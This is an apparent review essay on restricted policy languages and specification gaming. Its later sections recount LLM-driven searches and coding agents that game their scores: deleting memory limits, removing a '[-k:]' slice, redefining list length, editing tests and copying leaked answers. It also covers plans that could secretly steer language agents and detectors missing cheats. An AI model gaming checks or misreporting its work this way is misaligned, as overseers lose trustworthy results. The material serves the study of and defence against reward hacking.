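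Newer models still make mistakes on related tasks. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) ran a similar test on 587 policies that determine who may use which computer resources. Reasoning models correctly rebuilt between 36.0% and 93.7% of the policies from their own explanations, depending on the model. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether models could predict if programs would run successfully under a given set of language rules. They were wrong on about 11% to 18% of programs written by people and more often on programs generated by machines, where they frequently judged invalid programs to be valid. Policies found by search are also machine-written, so results on human-written code may overstate how well models read them.

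*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a language model may explain a policy from background knowledge of the game instead of describing the policy accurately. For example, its explanation of the Pong tree might be that the paddle follows the ball, because that is how people play Pong.

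## Where excluded behaviour can return

Reading a program and proving things about it both start from its text and a description of the world it runs in. A designer can remove planning or memory from the text and still get a system that plans or remembers, because the missing part can come from a built-in function, a long number, the floor of the room or whatever runs the program.

### Functions with a planner inside

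*ALFWorld* (2020) describes a simulated home where an agent does chores by issuing short text commands. When the agent issues the single command goto, a standard shortest-path algorithm called A* searches a ready-made map of the room and returns a list of small movements. The robot carries them out without checking its surroundings on the way. The commands for handling objects rely on Mask R-CNN, a neural network that identifies the pixels belonging to each object.

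Suppose a designer adds a goto command to a language of decision trees. The trees themselves still cannot search, but whenever a tree reaches a leaf that reads "goto sink", the system searches for the shortest route to the sink and the robot follows it. Changing "sink" to "stairs" sends the robot to the stairs in the same way, so the system now has the kind of planner that the designer chose decision trees to avoid.

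A command can also check the state of the environment when the grammar has no way to express such checks. When Moraes and colleagues asked a language model to write programs for a strategy game, they removed if-statements from the programming language to make it easier for the model to use. The command harvest(5) sends five workers to gather resources. The code behind that command has to locate the resources, so the program responds to the map even though its text contains no if-statements.

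In both cases, the grammar restricts how a program combines its functions but not what happens inside them. To close this gap, a designer has to check the code of every function as part of the policy. This is feasible for A*, because people can define a shortest path exactly and test the answer on any map. It is much harder for Mask R-CNN, because nobody can define exactly which pixels make up a mug. Limiting a function's inputs also helps. If the sink and the cupboard are the only permitted destinations, no program can target the stairs, although the route to the cupboard may still cross them.

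### Numbers that hold a table

Grammars often leave the numbers in a program open for the search to fill in. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how much a number can hold. This formula can reproduce any list of data to any chosen precision:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α).

Here x is the position in the list, τ sets the precision, and α is the only number fitted to the data. Fitting α stores the whole list in it without learning anything from the data, and the rest of the formula extracts one entry at a time. To illustrate in decimals, suppose α = 0.4132. Multiplying by 10 gives 4.132, where 4 is the first entry and 0.132 holds the other three. Boué calculates that α needs about 2,400 digits to store 1,000 entries of 8 bits each.

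A 12-digit whole number can encode any of Karel's 1.5 × 10¹¹ memoryless policies, and ordinary computer numbers hold about 16 digits. A language with one adjustable constant and enough arithmetic to extract its digits can therefore express any of these policies in a single line. That line looks simpler than 15 nested if-else statements, but nobody can tell from reading it what the robot will do unless they decode the number.

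Programs in languages without this arithmetic can store a table in their branches instead. *Automatic Programming* (2024) describes a program that returns the first output for the first input, the second output for the second input, and so on. It passes every test in the list but is useless for anything else.

The remedy is to limit a program's total size in bits, counting the digits of its constants as well as its lines. An arbitrary table of actions for every square and direction in a 20×20 room takes about 3,700 bits, so a limit of 1,000 bits rules out most such tables. The limit doesn't exclude a table with a regular pattern, because a short program can generate it.

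### Markers as memory

In a programming exercise, Conklin asks students to make Karel put a single marker in the middle of a street, and warns that this is difficult "because Karel cannot count". Karel gets the same readings on every square away from the ends of the street, and a program has too few internal states to find the middle of a long street by itself.

With extra markers, the robot can find the middle of a row of squares. It puts one marker at each end, then walks back and forth, moving each marker one square inwards in turn until they meet. The program doesn't need to store a number, because the gap between the markers shows how many squares are left.

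Markers can also do the counting more directly. In the next example, the robot starts on a pile of markers in an otherwise empty corridor and has to walk one square for each marker in the pile:

```
while markersPresent:
    pickMarker
    while markersPresent:
        pickMarker; move; putMarker
        turnLeft; turnLeft; move
        turnLeft; turnLeft
    move
```

With three markers, the robot keeps one, carries the other two to the next square one at a time, and steps onto that square. It then keeps another, carries the last one forward and steps again. Finally, it picks up the last marker and takes a third step. The same program works for a pile of any size if the corridor is long enough.

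Stanford's *Assignment 1. Karel the Robot* includes the street problem with an extra rule. Karel may put down as many markers as it needs but must pick up all except the one in the middle. The finished street therefore doesn't show that the robot used the floor as memory.

An 8×8 room with at most one marker on each square can store 64 bits, while a program with 20 internal states can store fewer than five. *Karel the Robot as a Turing Machine* (University at Buffalo, 2004) uses markers in a classroom version of Karel as the symbols of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one marker for a 1 and two for a 0. With unlimited floor space and markers, such a robot could carry out any computation. A robot without variables can therefore still run an interpreter for another language if it has enough floor to write on.

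A few markers can replace a lot of internal memory. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (2018) considers a robot that has to explore any network of up to n identical-looking junctions. The robot needs no markers if it has on the order of log n bits of internal memory, but with a fixed amount of memory it needs on the order of log log n markers. Squaring the number of junctions therefore adds only a constant number of markers. *Learning Policies with External Memory* similarly gives a learning agent's memoryless policy some external bits that it can read and change. With enough of these bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system behave optimally, even if the agent's sensors can't tell some states apart.

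An agent may start using its environment in this way without being rewarded for it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal on a 13×13 grid and rewarded them only for reaching it. Without a path on the floor, linear agents needed at least 256 adjustable weights per action to reach the goal. When the floor showed the shortest path, agents with as few as 16 weights reached it reliably.

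A path drawn by the researchers is more like a signpost than a memory. But in another experiment, the agent left a fading trail as it moved. With the trail, an agent with 256 weights per action did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail. Martin and colleagues found a statistically significant effect at only one of the sizes they tested, so the evidence for memory that agents create themselves is weaker.

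Deleting putMarker removes only the obvious way for a robot to write on the floor. If the room is full of markers, the robot can also write by picking them up, and just driving around may leave tracks in the dust. A designer who needs a firm limit on memory has to check the program and the room together. If nothing should carry over, someone also has to reset the room between runs.

### Many short programs in a row

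Limits on one program may not hold for a series of programs. If each program may remove at most one marker, 20 runs can still empty a room of 20 markers. Repeated runs can also make up for syntax the language lacks. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a policy for the parking task needs no loops, because the system runs the policy again after every action. If the policy's inputs include the last action, even a decision tree can move the car back and forth until the car is clear.

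In *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) got around LEAPS's difficulty in finding long programs by repeatedly choosing short ones. They trained a neural network to choose each short Karel program based on the state in which the previous one left the room. In a task called CleanHouse, where the robot must move through several rooms, single programs from LEAPS averaged 0.18 and the sequences averaged 1.00. A better set of training programs explains only a little of this gain, since it raised LEAPS's own score to 0.28.

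The sequences were longer than LEAPS's programs, but the network that chose them also had a memory and took in the state of the grid, whereas a Karel program has only its five tests. Liu and colleagues join the chosen programs end to end and present them as one long program. Every line is valid Karel, but in a different room the network may choose different programs. The long program therefore shows what the robot did on one occasion, but the policy itself is still in the network.

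A designer can close this gap by also using the restricted language for the part that chooses the next program, and by limiting the whole series of runs as well as each run. Any proof then has to hold from every state an earlier run could leave behind, much as the toy Pong proof covered every return of the ball.

### When a language model writes the program

A language model that writes programs plays a similar role to the network that chose programs for CleanHouse. The grammar limits which programs the model can submit but not how it chooses them. Choosing one of Karel's memoryless policies takes about 37 bits, or 37 yes-or-no decisions. If the program then stays fixed, people can read and test everything the model contributed. If the model writes a new program after every run, the decisions add up and later ones can depend on what happened earlier, so the model is in effect the policy and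 the programs are its actions.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that agents that plan in readable language are safer, even when that language is ordinary English. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in text files. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One of its agents starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for votes.

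Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see three advantages in language agents. First, designers can state a goal in words instead of a score. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. Second, designers can explain which things are means and which are ends. Agents trained to open chests with scarce keys went on to collect keys for their own sake when keys were plentiful, but a designer could tell a language agent that the keys are for opening chests. Third, people can read the agent's plans and stop dangerous ones.

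Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate the size of the benefit. They start from a 2021 estimate by Carlsmith, which implies a chance of about 10% that, if general AI arrives, humans will lose control of it with catastrophic results. Reducing three of the four probabilities behind that estimate lowers the total to 0.05%, or to 1.9% with more modest reductions. They chose the size of these reductions by judgement, and no experiment supports a particular figure.

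The main objection is that the underlying model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and no way to tell which answers would steer the agent. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. Critics reply that a capable model could work out from its prompts and the memory files what sort of loop it is part of, then write ordinary-looking plans that steer the loop. But a model that serves many users processes each prompt separately and keeps no memory of it afterwards.

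In some recent agents, the model doesn't have to work out its role because the prompt states it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes an ALFWorld prompt that tells the model it is the planner for an agent and that a separate executor will carry out its plan. The argument about memory is stronger, because a scheme that lasts for many steps has to leave some trace. But the argument assumes that people will recognise the trace, and a sentence that looks harmless to them may mean something more to the model.

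The executor's prompt raises a different problem, because it describes each step of the plan as a hint and tells the model to ignore the step if the task needs something else. This is sensible when the mug is not where the planner expected, but the plan people read then does not determine what the agent does. A small formal language such as Karel has an advantage over English here, because an interpreter runs the program exactly as written. Replacing the second model with an interpreter would make the agent follow the plan, but the agent would then fail more often when the plan was wrong.

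Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest using a second model to grade each plan for danger, which helps only if the danger is visible in the plan. They also suggest giving agents better memory and tools while leaving the underlying reasoning at about the level of GPT-4. Developers have since built agents on much stronger models. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* makes the more modest claim that progress on such agents is good for safety, because their parts do understandable tasks and communicate in understandable ways.

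The philosopher Yum objects that systems which are easier to align are also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original argument was only about catastrophes in which humans lose control.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

These gaps matter more when a search is optimising for a goal that the restriction was meant to block. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. If a system chooses whatever best serves its objective, and a designer forbids that option without changing the objective, the system will choose the next best option, which is often very similar. In one example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, the AI switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it starts looking for a new one.

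The marker-juggling program from earlier, which scored 50 points in 100 actions, shows the same pattern. Suppose the designer still pays a point for each marker picked up but forbids putMarker immediately after pickMarker. The search can insert a turn between them:

```
while markersPresent:
    pickMarker
    turnLeft
    putMarker
```

This program scores 34 in 100 actions. Properly clearing a room of ten markers scores only 10, so the search still returns a program that cleans nothing.

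If the designer deletes putMarker instead, the search has no close substitute for it, and the best it can do is clear the room. Arbital gives a similar exception in noughts and crosses. If a player must avoid the centre, we can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works just like it. The argument that excluded behaviour returns applies where the domain is too complicated for such a check and the designer can't define exactly what counts as a good result. Chess is too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep adding bans.

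Arbital recommends listing approved strategies instead of permitting everything except a list of bad ones. A grammar partly does this, because a program can use only the functions the grammar lists. But the designer approves those functions one at a time, and bad behaviour may come from a combination of them or from what happens in the room afterwards. If a helpful person refills the room with markers whenever it is empty, a robot without putMarker can again earn points forever.

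In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, largely agrees but doubts that sensible developers would build a system that maximises an explicit goal and then patch its bad solutions. He would rather avoid maximising an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspects that the alternatives would end up maximising something anyway. Whoever is right about advanced AI, the argument applies directly to most of the program searches described here, because they maximise an explicit score.

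### Limiting how an agent plans

Some proposals try to limit how an agent plans, whatever its goal, for example by allowing only short plans or plans whose effects stay within a small area. Similarly, a chess program that skips every move that gives up the queen will never choose one, and its designer doesn't need to understand how it evaluates positions. Policy languages without loops or storage are a simple version of this approach.

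Nobody yet knows which limits would make a generally capable agent safe while leaving it able to do useful work. Supporters hope that all such agents will share a few basic structures, so that a limit worked out for one could apply to the others, but this is still a guess. The limits also have to cover the whole system, because a planner that looks only three moves ahead can still get through a large maze if it runs again after every step and drops markers where it has been.

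## What happens when language models may edit only part of a program

Programs produced by automatic search have gamed their scores for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes two cases. In one, from the 1990s, an evolved controller had to bring landing aircraft to a gentle stop. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In the other, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code gave it full marks because there was nothing left to compare.

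Denying programs access to the files would have prevented the second trick but not the first, which needed only the aircraft's brakes. Like the landing controller, the robot that shoves clutter under the table in *AI Finds a Way*, the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, exploits what the score does not measure without changing the scoring code.

In current systems, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise the program's score. The model usually writes in Python, which can express any computation, so the grammar gives little protection. Designers instead limit which lines the model may change.

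### Whole files or marked parts

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search on ten problems from computer systems research, such as deciding when to rent cheap but unreliable machines. As in FunSearch, the search builds on the programs that score best. The scores usually come from a simulator. The researchers used three open-source search systems with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each combination three times, for up to 100 rounds.

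The model can either return the whole file, called a full rewrite, or quote a few lines and supply replacements, called diff-based editing. In diff-based editing, the designer marks the part of the file where replacements are allowed. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made gaming significantly more frequent and more subtle, but they give examples rather than rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

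One task was to assign language models to graphics processors (GPUs), each with limited memory. The memory limit was a variable that could be outside the marked part. In a full rewrite, the model deleted it. The program should then have crashed when it tried to read the limit, but the new code caught the error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. Another task was to find cheap routes for copying data to several cloud regions. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses routes, but a full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

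A third case shows that a narrower limit can still allow a program to raise its score without doing the task properly. Some language models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The task was to spread the experts over GPUs so that no GPU had much more work than the others. Part of the score was the average load divided by the highest load. If four GPUs process 40, 30, 20 and 10 pieces of text, the average is 25 and this part of the score is 25/40, or 0.625. A program that ignores most of the text and leaves 10 pieces on each GPU gets 1, the maximum. The search found a similar program, which balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.

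Cheng and colleagues don't say whether this program came from a full rewrite or from smaller edits. Either could have produced it, because the code that the model was supposed to improve sets how much capacity each expert gets. They fixed the problem by requiring at least one copy of every expert, which changed the scoring rules rather than the editing limits.

Whether a model games its score can also depend on how much of the design it may edit. In another task, the model redesigned a team of AI agents that write software, and the score was 1/(1 + number of failures found). When the model could change the agents' roles and how they communicated, the team's success on programming tasks rose from 40% to 47%. A version with new ways of checking work reached 53%. When the model could also add and remove agents, it removed the agent that checked the work, which avoided the penalty for failed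 checks, but success fell to 30%.

Restricting edits more tightly does not necessarily make the search worse. OpenEvolve, one of the three systems in the main comparison, was set to allow only diff-based edits, and it found the best solution in 9 of 20 cases, more than either of the others. The systems differ in many other ways, so this result shows only that a search can do well without full rewrites. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with diff-based edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

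They also suggest limiting the number of lines that change, and compare this to penalties that keep a policy close to its previous version. But as Wahi warned earlier, a small change to the text can greatly alter behaviour.

### Markers that the software ignored

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this problem that involved a five-character edit. When a language model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). An eviction policy saves memory by discarding most of these results. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for policies that save memory without making the model much worse at finding information in the text. In their strictest test, the policy had to discard 88% of the results, so for a text of 4,096 tokens it should have kept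 the results for about 490.

Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6, almost matching the model's 95.7 with nothing discarded, because both policies kept every token. The original code rearranged the tokens so that the k most important came last, then selected them with `[-k:]`. The evolved code left out those five characters and returned the whole list, and the scoring code didn't check the list's length. With the characters restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best policy that kept only k tokens.

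In those runs, the model had permission to edit the selection code. A later version of the starting program used markers to allow edits only to the formula that ranks tokens, and a comment explained that the rest was protected. In a run of 1,500 rounds with this version, the best program after 1,073 rounds legitimately scored 90.7. At round 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 replaced it. The model had deleted the same five characters, this time from code outside the markers. OpenEvolve applied the edit because it did not check whether edits fell inside the markers.

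Poudel and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the prompt told the model to stay inside the markers. They propose three fixes: a sentence in the prompt stating the rule, about ten lines of code to reject edits outside the markers, and a check on the length of the output.

A sentence in the prompt makes forbidden edits less likely, but only if the model follows it. Software that rejects such edits rules them out, so it would have stopped the program from round 1,264. It would not have stopped the two earlier policies, because they changed only code that the model was allowed to edit. The length check would have caught all three, because it tests the result and not the location of the edit. However, it covers only this one flaw in the scoring, so a policy that returned the right number of tokens could still exploit another.

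This also complicates the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. They write that diff-based editing cannot change code outside the marked part, but they also used OpenEvolve. If their version had the same gap, the memory limit was safer under diff-based editing only because small edits were less likely to reach it.

Narrowing the editable part seems to have helped the honest search. When policies had to discard 83% of the tokens, a 500-round run reached 73.4 with the wider editable part and 90.1 with the narrower one. The narrower version also listed more useful measurements by name, so the improvement may have come from the list.

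How a cheating program is handled after it is caught also matters, because later programs may build on it. Poudel and colleagues reject invalid programs outright. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving them a low score instead, since a broken program may contain a good idea. That is sensible for a program with a typing error, but it could let later programs reuse a cheat.

### A list with a false length

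AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, protects its scoring code more firmly. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function, and the system cannot modify the evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. One participant reported that a program had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

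The study doesn't give the code, but a few lines of Python are enough. Suppose the score is the number of points in a list that the program returns:

```
class MyList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

When the evaluation function checks the length of such a list, Python runs the program's own definition of length and returns one million, even if the list is empty. The evaluation function is still as the user wrote it, but it relies on an operation that the program has redefined.

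A small policy language can prevent this trick. Karel programs can't define new types, so they can't change how counting works. In Python, the evaluation function can prevent it by accepting only plain numbers written as text and counting them itself.

AlphaEvolve's interface also has an agent that checks the evaluation function for known weaknesses before an expensive run begins. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent useful, but gaming of the evaluation function remained common. Participants often had to watch a run, find the loophole, change the function and start again.

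Some cheating is easy to spot because the scores are impossible. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gave agents unrestricted access to the files in their workspaces. The agents had to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of the radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Without any check for cheating, the stronger of two models produced scores above 10 billion. No circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the sum can't exceed 13.

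With every score above 3 discarded, the best result was 2.636, as good as any from the runs where a second agent inspected each program for cheating. But a program that falsely reported a score of 2.64 would pass this test.

The inspecting agent flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs as cheats, or 16.6% when the model could look up earlier attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more. The evidence is weak because each condition had only two runs. The weaker model also did all the inspecting, so it may have missed cheats in its own programs. However, it produced no impossible scores even when its programs weren't inspected.

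### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating without having to identify it in each program. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its cheating rate. The instructions told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any flawed ones.

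When one expected answer in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects and 2.9% of tasks that involved writing a single function. Across the eight models tested, stronger models generally cheated more, but two newer Claude models cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so capability alone doesn't determine how much a model cheats. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

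By default, the models could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because seeing the tests helps with honest work too. Hiding tests is much like leaving a sensor out of a policy language, because a model can't tailor its program to information it can't see.

Making the tests read-only was a compromise. The models solved about as many of the original tasks as with full access, and editing the tests no longer helped them because the scoring used the original versions. The restriction worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used more varied methods, including some that read-only tests don't prevent. They wrote programs that recognised the test and gave the expected answer, or that gave different answers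 to the same question on successive calls. One GPT-5 program created an error code that counted as equal to any text, much like the list with a false length.

A rule stated in a prompt can be unreliable. Every prompt that Zhong and colleagues compared on the single-function tasks included the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With a loosely worded prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of these tasks when the tests contradicted each other. With the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the large software projects, a similar change of wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

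For some models, having a way to give up worked better than stricter wording. When models could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the large projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This option gives the model another action rather than removing one.

Every pass on these tasks is a cheat, so researchers can also use them to measure how much cheating a detector misses. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models act as detectors by reading records of successful cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the single-function tasks but only 42% to 65% on the large projects. One detector missed a case because the cheating model had explained its change as "backward compatibility", meaning that it kept old features working. If a detector catches only half the cheating, a measured rate of 8% could mean a true rate of 16%.

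### Fewer exploits, or fewer detected

The same uncertainty affects the most encouraging result on restricted access. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as searching large log files or making a program run faster, that they could solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. It recorded every command and file access and used fixed rules to decide whether a run contained an exploit. Separate code that the models could not access checked whether the final answer was correct, so a run could be correct and still contain an exploit.

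Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the scoring code, checking intermediate steps and randomising intermediate outputs. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter and better protected scoring cut exploits by 41.5% when used alone, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%.

Some of this fall is a real reduction in gaming. In one task, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found the answers in a folder that the scoring system had left nearby and copied them in two steps. In the hardened environment the folder was gone, and o3 solved the task honestly.

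But the rules count any reading of that folder as an exploit, so removing the folder brings this part of the count to zero whatever the model would otherwise have done. The fall shows that Thaman removed opportunities for exploits, but it doesn't show that the models became less inclined to use them. That may be enough for a designer who controls the environment, but it is less reassuring if the model will later work somewhere with other folders.

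The models may also have switched to exploits that the rules don't detect, so Thaman calls the reported rates lower bounds. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had passed found no missed exploits, but the sample is small. If 5% of such runs contained a hidden exploit, a sample of 50 would contain none about 8% of the time, and 5% is nearly as large as the whole fall of 5.7 percentage points.

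The steady success rate is slightly informative. It fell by only 0.4 points, but would have fallen by up to 5.7 if all the runs that lost their shortcut had gone from correct to failing. Most of those runs must therefore have been failing already or have reached the right answer another way. The success rate doesn't distinguish honest solutions from other shortcuts. Still, the most likely explanation is that hardening removed most of the gaming, because it took away the materials for several shortcuts and checked the work more directly. A larger manual check of runs from the hardened environment would test this better than the success rate does.

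Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. A typical honest solution now took 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

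The increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain a rise in all 13 models. Exploits were therefore possible on the standard tasks even when a model's rate was zero. Training also affects how often models use exploits. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited only 0.6% of the standard tasks.

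A model can become more likely to cheat when a task gets harder to do honestly, but it can't open a folder that doesn't exist, however hard the task is. Thaman still expects hardening the environment to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless designers keep improving it.
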